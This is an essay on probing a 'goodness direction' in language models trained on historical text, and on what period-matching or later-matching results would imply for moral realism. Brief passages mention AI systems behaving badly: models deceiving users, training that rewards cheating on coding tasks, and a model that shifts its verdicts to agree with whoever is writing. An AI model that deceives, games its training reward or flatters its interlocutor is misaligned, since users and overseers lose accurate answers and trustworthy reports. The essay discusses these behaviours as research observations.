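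A researcher could look for a second direction using passages in which the speaker disagrees with the usual view of an act, such as a highwayman boasting about a robbery or a cheat sneering at an honest shopkeeper. If a direction still places the robbery on the bad side, it does not track what the speaker approves of, although it may track what writers in general approve of.

If both directions place the reversed items on the period's side, the wrong-direction explanation becomes less likely. If they disagree, researchers must choose between them by a rule set in advance, such as taking the direction that does better on a new set of boasts and sneers.

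### Having a concept and applying it correctly

Philosophers distinguish between having a concept and applying it correctly. A juror can understand what "guilty" means and still convict an innocent person because a witness lied. A model may also have the concept of goodness and still misapply it because it has learned false facts or is too small. But if the direction tracks approval, it represents a different concept, which the model may be applying correctly.

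In *Dialogue*, davidad compares the model to a calculus student who has grasped differentiation but still makes a mistake in an exam. Davidad adds that such a student makes different mistakes from one who has not grasped it, and is much more likely to improve with practice. So the pattern of a model's errors may be more informative than their number. If a model is misapplying goodness, its errors should be concentrated where its facts are wrong or the reasoning is long, and should become less frequent once someone supplies the fact or the missing step. If the direction tracks approval, its departures from the later view should depend on what most writers thought.

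### How people can mean goodness and be wrong about slavery

This distinction raises the question of what makes it true that writers who called slavery "good" were wrong about goodness, rather than using the word to mean something else.

Boyd defends moral realism, the view that moral statements are true or false largely independently of anyone's opinion, and that ordinary reasoning can improve moral knowledge. Boyd's answer extends a theory about words like "water". People used that word for H₂O long before chemists knew the formula, because H₂O was what they drank and washed in, and their dealings with it shaped what they said.

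In Boyd's version of the theory, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of that property. These processes include recognising clear cases by rough methods, handing down roughly true beliefs, and deferring to people who know more. The property then "regulates" the word's use.

Boyd proposes that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with the conditions that help them support one another, such as mutual respect and democracy. An act is good to the extent that it promotes these things. Health is a similar property. Its many parts tend to go together, and it has borderline cases that no amount of medical knowledge would settle.

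A property can regulate the use of a word even if people make serious mistakes about the property. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time. In the same way, Boyd argues, people could mean goodness by "good" and be badly wrong about slavery. They could see how wrong slavery was only after the first experiments with democracy.

Boyd also argues that the doctrine of the divine right of kings could serve kings and aristocrats only because talk of rights had some real connection elsewhere to other people's needs. The defences of slavery seem to fit this argument. Adams and Fitzhugh claimed that slaves lived better than the free poor, which would have been pointless unless readers expected a good institution to be good for the people in it.

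If this account is right, a direction that matches the period does not show that the period's writers meant something other than goodness. The account depends on how the use of a word changes as evidence comes in, and a direction from one model shows that use at only one date, so models with successive cutoffs would show more. It is also unclear whether the account applies to language models, since they are trained only on what people wrote, whereas people encounter kindness and cruelty directly.

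### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons first published their objection to this theory in 1991. They adapted Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. It seems clear that "water" means H₂O here and XYZ there. An Earthling who says "this is not water" about a glass of XYZ does not contradict a Twin Earthling who says "this is water".

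Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes the moral version. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" much as we do, to decide how to act and to reason about well-being. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the word is maximising overall happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is being something a person could will as a universal law. Boyd's theory then implies that the word refers to a different property on each planet. If an Earthling calls killing one innocent person to save many "good" and a twin calls it "not good", the theory implies that they are not contradicting each other, any more than the two people with the glass were. Yet they plainly seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory turns moral realism into a kind of relativism.

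Past writers could pose the same problem. Suppose that order and rank regulated the word "good" among defenders of slavery, whereas human welfare regulates it now. Their claim that slavery was good would then have been about order and rank, and it might have been true. Nobody today could say that the defenders had misapplied the concept of goodness.

Väyrynen replies that the objection leaves out the theory's requirement that using the word must help people find out more about the property. If people on both planets keep investigating what is good, without bias, and their uses of the word converge, the same property was very probably regulating both uses. The theory then implies that they were disagreeing about that property.

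If the two planets' uses of "good" never converge, the planets must differ in some deeper way. The word may play a different role in life on one planet, or the people there may have started with beliefs too far from the truth, or they may use unreliable methods. Given such a difference, it is no longer clear that people on both planets mean the same thing by "good", and the objection depends on this being clear. On this view, people disagreed over slavery in the past because self-interest and other biases delayed convergence.

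This reply works only if the added condition is plausible, and Väyrynen does not claim to settle whether it is. Other realists have answered differently. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord argues that the kinds that regulate moral words are those that matter to moral theory, not those that science uses to explain events. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli argues that the thought experiment loses its force when fully described. The dispute continues, and in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their example against a critic who thinks the intuitions behind it are unreliable.

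### Why relativists expect this result and realists survive it

Relativists hold that moral statements are true or false only relative to some group's norms. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. Both would expect a goodness direction to match its period, because on either view the text contains nothing moral for the direction to track beyond the writers' norms or attitudes.

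But a realist can expect the same result. A model trained on text from before Copernicus would probably represent the Earth as the centre of the universe, and nobody would conclude that there are no facts in astronomy. Suppose the relativist gives this result a probability of 95 per cent and the realist gives it 85 per cent. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should, after seeing the result, lower their confidence in realism from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

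The parallel test on scientific facts could make the result more informative. If the truth direction matched later science where the period was wrong, but the moral direction still matched the period's views, the relativist would have the simpler explanation. The realist could still answer, following Boyd, that class interests have heavily distorted moral inquiry, so old text contains less usable evidence about morals than about geology.

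The result also would not show that the earlier view of slavery was as good as the later one. Wilson argues that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because denying this would imply that we have learned nothing about slavery since. Someone who thinks that opinions changed without anyone learning a moral truth will reject this argument, and no probe can settle which view is right.

### Fixing a period's errors in place

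Developers could use a goodness direction to screen an AI system's plans, or to train the system by rewarding outputs that score well. If the direction came from the Southern press of the 1850s, training would probably reward the system for helping to return runaway slaves and penalize it for helping to hide them.

Such errors could outlast their period. Qiu and colleagues warn that AI systems influence what their users believe, and so may reinforce prevailing values and lock in misguided moral beliefs. If most people in 1850 had taken moral advice from such a system, the next generation might have had fewer dissenters to read, and developers might have trained the next system partly on the previous one's answers.

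Every model trained on today's text has a cutoff too. Wilson expects people in the future to be appalled by our prisons, call centres, arms trade and nuclear weapons. These practices already have critics, so a model can at least learn the criticism. Its training text would contain no criticism of an error that nobody has noticed, and the people who rate its verdicts would share that error.

Anthropic writes in its constitution for the Claude models that training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing, and that people need enough control to correct such errors. rickmossart reports in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'* that Anthropic also tells Claude in the constitution that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". The people in charge can't correct an error they share with the model, but keeping control lets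 them correct it once they change their minds.

A direction that matches the moral views of its period could still be useful if it changed in response to argument and evidence. There was more hope for a slaveholder who could be persuaded by Frederick Douglass's autobiography than for one whom nothing could persuade. Qiu and colleagues propose a similar idea called "progress alignment", in which algorithms learn to imitate how human moral progress happens.

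A model may change its verdict because it tends to agree with whoever is writing, as Talkie seemed to when the commenter framed homosexuality favourably. To check for this, a researcher could measure how far the score moves after a sound argument, after an unsound argument of the same length and tone, and after simple praise for the act. An 1850s model should respond to Douglass's arguments much more than to Fitzhugh's.

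Somebody has to decide which arguments are sound, and most readers in Charleston in 1850 would have chosen Fitzhugh's defense of slavery. It would be safer to begin with cases that nobody disputes. If a model condemns a maid for stealing a spoon, evidence that she was in another town that day should change its judgment, and a remark about her charming manners should not.

Even a model that passed these tests might lack the evidence it needed. If Boyd is right that people learned how wrong slavery was partly from experiments with democracy, a model could not have learned all of that by reasoning about older text. Developers would have to keep adding new evidence and refitting the direction, and people would need the power to overrule it in the meantime.

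## What it would show if the direction sides with the later view

Suppose instead that the direction from the 1913 model matches the later view on 80 per cent of the reversed items. It places a woman voting on the good side and compulsory sterilisation on the bad side, although most writers in the training text disagreed. Researchers should first look for explanations that involve no moral insight, because misdated books are common and nobody has yet shown a language model anticipating a moral change.

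### What the controls would leave

The controls could rule out four such explanations. If they showed no sign of leakage, the model's verdicts very probably came from text written before the cutoff. If the match were just as close on items on which dissent was rare, copying a minority of writers could not fully explain it. If the match held for painless matters such as voting, associations with suffering would not explain it. If it held for several wordings of each item, it would not depend on how a present-day researcher phrased the test.

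The model would be disagreeing with most of its sources on several unrelated subjects, using only what those sources contained. But if the direction matched the later view on every item, that would be a reason to search again for leakage. Later opinion is probably wrong about something, and a model that had worked out from old text what is good would be unlikely to share all of today's mistakes.

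### Principles the period already had

Perhaps the later view followed from things people already believed. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams describes progress in moral belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have. Progress in practice comes when they act on that understanding or build it into their institutions. On this account, people who turned against slavery came to see what the concept of justice they already had required. The Germantown Quakers' appeal to the Golden Rule is an early example.

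A model might extend a principle to more people than its training text did, if the text stated the principle often but applied it too narrowly. One such principle in 1913 was that people who pay taxes should have a say in how the government spends them. A researcher could compare the scores of "a man voting" and "a man who pays taxes voting", then do the same for a woman. If mentioning taxes raises the woman's score as much as the man's, the direction extends the principle to women, even if most writers didn't.

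The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) distinguishes widening the scope of an old principle from recognising a new value or a new kind of being that matters morally. If Moody-Adams's account explains the result, the model should match the later view more often on reversals that widened an old principle. It should do worse on an item such as "draining a marsh for farmland", which people later questioned partly for the sake of wildlife. The blog also reports Moody-Adams's claim that moral progress is always local, so a model could do well on votes for women and badly on the treatment of prisoners.

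This explanation has a weakness, which is that general principles rarely settle how to apply them. A planter could accept the Golden Rule and still defend slavery by saying that, in the slave's place, he would want a kind master and regular meals. The later view may therefore have been one of several positions compatible with the period's principles, and something else would have to explain why the direction matches it.

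Moody-Adams's account also leaves open whether the principles are true. *Moral Progress and Education* argues that one can use her criterion for moral progress without accepting moral realism. A model that extended the principles of 1913 would show that they applied more widely than most people of the time thought. Both a realist and an anti-realist could accept that.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

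Michael Huemer (2016) makes a more ambitious argument from moral history in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Over the centuries, many societies have moved towards what he calls liberal values: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments abolished judicial torture and slavery, and gave women the vote.

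Huemer concludes that people are slowly discovering that liberal values are correct. He argues that the changes do not look like random drift because they fit a single moral outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. They also came too fast for genetic evolution to explain, as with the decline of racism in America in the 1960s. Separate explanations for each change seem inadequate too. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to help win a war, but that does not explain why every other country also abolished slavery.

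Huemer thinks that reason gives people some access to moral truths, much as it does to mathematical ones, but that culture and emotion distort their judgment. He proposes that moral change happens gradually, as a few people in each generation who are slightly less biased than their neighbours persuade others to shift their views a little. In the seventeenth century, for example, the English philosopher John Locke defended toleration for people of other religions but refused it to atheists. Once people had accepted his position, later reformers could argue for including atheists.

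Under this mechanism, a model with the limitations of Huemer's reformers should have a direction one step ahead of its sources. The mechanism doesn't predict a jump from the morals of 1787 to those of today. For example, a model trained on text up to 1680 might favour tolerating Catholics but still condemn tolerating atheists. Researchers could look for this pattern in models with successive cutoffs by checking whether each moral change appears in the direction a few decades before it becomes common in print.

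Huemer's argument is also about people, and he takes their capacity for moral insight to be part of their general capacity to reason. Even if a program trained to predict text had a similar capacity, it is unclear whether it would use it to judge right and wrong. A match with the later view would be some evidence that the program used such a capacity, but only if simpler explanations failed.

### Replies that need no moral facts

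Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that an anti-realist can explain the historical trend more simply, through causes that historians already recognise. Hopster uses "anti-realist" for someone who holds either that no moral truths exist independently of people's minds or that nobody can know them. In Hopster's account, movements borrowed one another's arguments, so the campaigns against racism and sexism did not develop independently. Countries also became richer and traded more, and two world wars led governments to negotiate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

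Slavery illustrates the disagreement. People had argued against it long before anyone abolished it, so the discovery that it was wrong can't explain when abolition happened. Hopster cites historical research which found that abolition succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The historian Brown says that no country abolished slavery without the example or pressure of the British Empire, and thinks slavery could otherwise have lasted well into the twentieth century. Huemer plots the dates of abolition in 49 countries, but if Brown is right, those dates aren't independent and are closer to one observation than to 49.

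A period-trained model would avoid many of these objections. Text from before 1787 contains nothing about the Royal Navy's later campaign against the slave trade, the world wars or the Universal Declaration, so none of them could explain why a model trained on that text condemned slavery. In this respect the result would be better evidence than the historical trend. But two of the anti-realist's explanations would still apply, because they depend only on the text the model was trained on.

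One is coherence. Hopster stresses that people dislike holding inconsistent moral views. If a friend points out to someone that they condemn dog fighting but eat factory-farmed meat, they may look for a relevant difference or change their mind about one of the two. Training could have a similar effect on a model. A rule against taking things by force helps predict verdicts on hundreds of kinds of act, whereas an exception for slaveholding helps only with passages about slavery. A model might therefore learn the rule well and the exception badly, and so condemn slavery more than its sources did.

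Coherence alone does not determine which view a model will reach. A reader who found "all men are created equal" and a defence of slavery in the same newspaper could restore consistency by rejecting slavery or by deciding that slaves were not fully men. Hopster accepts that consistency has sometimes made societies less inclusive. Huemer would say that reaching the inclusive view requires a further moral insight, that the difference between the groups does not matter. Hopster replies that historical experience can supply that insight.

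A researcher could test this by adding passages about two invented societies to the training text of small models. In one society, writers condemn robbing strangers but allow people to rob left-handed ones. In the other, they approve of robbing strangers but protect left-handed ones. If the models lose the merciful exception as easily as the cruel one, a general bias toward simple rules would explain the effect. If they lose only the cruel exception, that bias is not enough to explain it, although the researcher would still have to rule out valence as the cause.

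The other surviving explanation is that the model extended a trend. British writers of the 1780s criticised slavery more than those of the 1750s had, and a model that represented this change might extrapolate it and rate slavery closer to the later view. Schwitzgebel (2025) notes in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that a trend could continue within a culture for decades or even centuries even if values are drifting at random. Extending a trend could therefore predict later views correctly without any moral progress having occurred.

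Researchers can separate trend extension from the other explanations by choosing items on which opinion was moving away from the later view at the cutoff. For example, support for compulsory sterilisation was growing in 1913, and Southern praise of slavery grew between 1830 and 1860. A direction that extended trends would rate both practices more favourably than the average writer did, so a direction that still rated them as wrong would need another explanation.

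Philosophers have proposed other causes of convergence that do not involve truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) argues that people's moral views can converge because of factors unrelated to reasoning. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) discusses Nathan Cofnas's proposal that self-interest explains the move to liberal values, and argues that the proposal has a gap. A model gains nothing from votes for women, so self-interest could affect its verdict only by influencing the writers of its training text.

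### How far the result would support realism

A model's verdict, like any other result, supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than rival theories did. Huemer uses the same standard to show how injustice could help explain abolition without physically causing anything. If the injustice of slavery made abolition more probable than it would otherwise have been, it is part of the explanation.

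On the previous section's figures, the relativist gives a match with the later view a probability of 5 per cent and the realist gives it 15 per cent, assuming that the direction must match one view or the other. Write R for realism, A for anti-realism and E for a match with the later view that survives all the controls. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | E) = P(E | R) P(R) ÷ [P(E | R) P(R) + P(E | A) P(A)]

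Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would raise their confidence in realism to

0.15 × 0.5 ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.75

This is a much larger change than the fall from 50 to 47 per cent after a match with the period, because both sides expected a match. But the 5 per cent is the probability given by an anti-realist who expects a model only to copy what most writers approved of. An anti-realist who expects models to make attitudes more coherent, or to extend trends, should give a higher probability to the direction siding with the later view.

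| Probability of the result under anti-realism | Probability under realism | Confidence in realism afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 75% |
| 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 15% | 15% | 50% |

In the last row, the result gives no support to realism, however impressive the model's verdicts are. Each side should write down its probability before the test, because an anti-realist who explains the result by coherence only after seeing it has fitted the theory to the evidence.

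The realist's 15 per cent is also open to dispute. Moral realism does not imply that old books contain enough evidence to work out the moral truth, or that predicting their words would lead a model to do so. A realist who doubts either claim should give the result a lower probability, and the result would then support realism less.

Comparing models trained on separate traditions could help distinguish the two theories. Suppose one model was trained on English text up to 1787 and another on Classical Chinese text up to 1840, and each model's moral direction classed as wrong some practices that its sources mostly accepted. If coherence explains this, each direction should be a more consistent version of its own tradition's morals, and the two might differ considerably. A realist would expect the directions to agree more than the traditions themselves did. Some agreement would be unsurprising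 on either theory, because people in both traditions disliked being beaten, robbed and separated from their children.

### Whether reading would be enough

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a reason to expect that a model could not get this far by learning from text. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people work out what they owe one another mainly by living under moral rules and finding out whether everyone can accept them. Imagining a situation and noting one's reaction is a poor substitute, because people often regret even real decisions that they thought about carefully.

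Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who condemned slavery. Condorcet thought women should have equal rights immediately, because any delay would violate those rights. He said slavery violated the slaves' rights too, but proposed a plan under which most people then being born into slavery would have stayed enslaved for decades. In Anderson's view, he was biased towards white women and did not notice.

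Anderson thinks powerful people seldom correct such biases by reflection. They need others to challenge them in ways that disrupt ordinary life. She calls this contention, and it includes strikes, boycotts, petitions and resistance by slaves. Slaves escaped, broke tools and left plantations without permission, and each act was "in effect a declaration" that they rejected the system. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south in large numbers to become slaves, which was evidence against the claim by slavery's defenders that slaves were better off than Northern workers.

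If Anderson is right, a model that learns only from text should have trouble reaching the later view. Nobody can go on strike against it or make it live under the rules it approves of, and it learns mostly from people whom the rules favoured. Its direction might then resemble Condorcet's position, with both "holding a man as a slave" and "freeing every slave at once" on the bad side.

But some evidence of contention reached print. Slaveholders advertised rewards for runaways in newspapers, and these notices show that many slaves wanted to leave, even if the advertiser approved of slavery. A model could in principle learn as much from them as from an abolitionist's sermon. To test this, a researcher could train two small models on the same text, after removing runaway notices, reports of revolts and books by formerly enslaved people from one copy and an equal amount of argument by white abolitionists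 from the other. Anderson's account suggests that the first model would oppose slavery less than the second.

Anderson's argument rests heavily on the abolition of slavery, and mostly on the American debate. A single case can't show that contention is necessary, especially when the economy was changing at the same time. Some groups have also gained legal protection without being able to organise, including cattle, under a British law against cruelty passed in 1822, and small children.

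Brown raises another difficulty by comparing the many Britons who thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it to people today who know that farming animals for meat is cruel but eat meat anyway. Contention may therefore have done more to make people act on a belief than to give them the belief. A probe is meant to detect something more like the belief, and reading might be enough to produce that. Condorcet's case also fits this objection, because he condemned slavery but showed bias when he had to decide what to do about it.

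A model also lacks one source of the bias Anderson describes, because it has no stake in slavery. It could still learn the bias from writers who had one. If a model trained without the resisters' words still matched the later view where dissent was rare, that would count against the claim that reflection cannot substitute for contention, though it would not show that reflection could have ended slavery.

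Moody-Adams's later book, *Making Space for Justice*, brings the two accounts closer together by treating social movements, including abolitionism, as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. Perhaps the principle that justified freeing the slaves was available all along, but most free people needed the slaves and their allies to make them apply it.

### Whether good is a natural abstraction

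The two participants in *Dialogue* would interpret the result very differently because they disagree about whether good is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that any sufficiently capable learner would arrive at because of how the world is. One of them, davidad, compares good to the integral in calculus. People could work out the area of a circle long before anyone defined integrals, and aliens would probably discover most of the same methods.

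davidad thinks that language models acquired this concept somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and those of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The proposed reason is that models become more capable partly by learning nearly all human concepts and "correcting" them, which means finding more coherent explanations. davidad accepts that models still deceive their users, and attributes this partly to training that rewards cheating on coding tasks.

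The other participant, Gabriel, replies that if morality were like calculus, it would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems, but people still disagree about abortion, prisons and how to raise children. davidad answers that the rights to life and property, the rule of law and better treatment of animals are such solutions. Gabriel replies that people qualify the first two so heavily that they clearly don't understand them. Gabriel thinks a model can learn "our understanding of Good" more easily than what is good.

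They also disagree about whether people's views converge. davidad expects people who keep exploring to reach the same conclusions eventually, though not within one lifetime. Gabriel points out that many great thinkers explored all their lives without converging, and worries that davidad became more confident partly by talking to language models, which adapt to their users. Probing a base model would at least avoid that problem, since it involves no conversation.

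Neither participant discusses a period-trained model, but their positions imply different results. On davidad's view, a sufficiently capable model trained on text up to 1913 should have corrected some of that period's morals. It should represent compulsory sterilisation as wrong, for example, since davidad calls coercive eugenics wrong. On Gabriel's view, the model should represent how people of 1913 understood good, and a more capable model should represent it more accurately.

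The most useful evidence would therefore come from models of different sizes trained on the same text. If the direction matches the later view on a larger share of the items with rare dissent as models become more capable, that would support davidad's account. If that share stays low or falls, it would support Gabriel's. A fall would also suggest that any match with the later view in the smaller models came from learning the period's exceptions badly.

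No available model could test davidad's claim properly. Even the larger model that Talkie's developers planned would fall well short of the abilities davidad has in mind, and there may not be enough old text to train a model that has them. If Talkie's direction matched the moral views of its period, davidad could reasonably say that the model was too weak.

Even if scores clearly rose with capability, that would not settle the argument about moral realism. The process davidad calls correcting concepts is close to the one Hopster uses to explain moral change without moral facts. davidad takes the result of that process to be goodness, while an anti-realist would take it to be a more coherent version of human attitudes, and both would predict the same scores. A commenter on the dialogue suggests another possibility, that models learn whichever view dominates. The commenter says that early versions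 of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes answered political questions with the dominant opinion among speakers of the language used.

### Judging the past by the present

Calling the match a success assumes that the later view is better. Schwitzgebel's imagined sceptic says that anyone who accepts their own culture's values will naturally find earlier values worse, and that a Spartan or a Virginian planter would say the same about ours. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with 26 hypothetical values, each of which a society holds to a degree between −1 and +1. Even if all 26 changed at random, people at the end would look back and see a path towards their own values.

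The choice of reversals has the same problem. People who hold the later view compile the list, and they remember the changes they are proud of. Huemer struggles to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but someone who thought duties to parents or to God mattered most could easily list changes for the worse. Hopster grants that the liberal trend is real but argues that selective examples and a Western perspective make it look stronger than it is. Including eugenics and Prohibition helps a little, but present-day researchers chose those too, and they mostly approve of how both ended.

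Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing questions before finding out which way opinion moved. Historians could list every moral question that writers argued about in a sample of periodicals from 1913 and draw 100 at random. Other people would then establish what later opinion was on each question. The later-view share would measure agreement with later opinion on a fair sample of questions, and researchers could report it without calling that opinion correct.

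The claim that the agreement reflects moral learning needs a further argument. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the turn against slavery was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. She answers that we can judge the process of change instead of its outcome, as Anderson (2023) summarises it in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. If people changed their minds because they reduced their biases or tried new ways of living, that is a reason to think the new view is better.

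A researcher could test whether the direction scores like cases alike. Eighteenth-century British writers condemned the enslavement of British sailors in North Africa, but many of them tolerated the enslavement of Africans in Jamaica. If the direction scored the two about equally while most of the writers judged them differently, its scores would be less partial than their judgments, by a standard they claimed to accept. A defender of slavery would answer that the cases were not alike, so someone would still have to make a moral judgment about which differences matter. That judgment is narrower than deciding in advance that the later view is right.

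The same assumption affects the stable items. Most people in 1913 thought it acceptable to kill a pig for bacon, and most people still do. If the direction placed "killing a pig for bacon" on the bad side, researchers would count this as an error and might reject the direction for making too many. If opinion later turns against eating meat, as Brown thinks it might, they would have to count the same result as a match with the later view.
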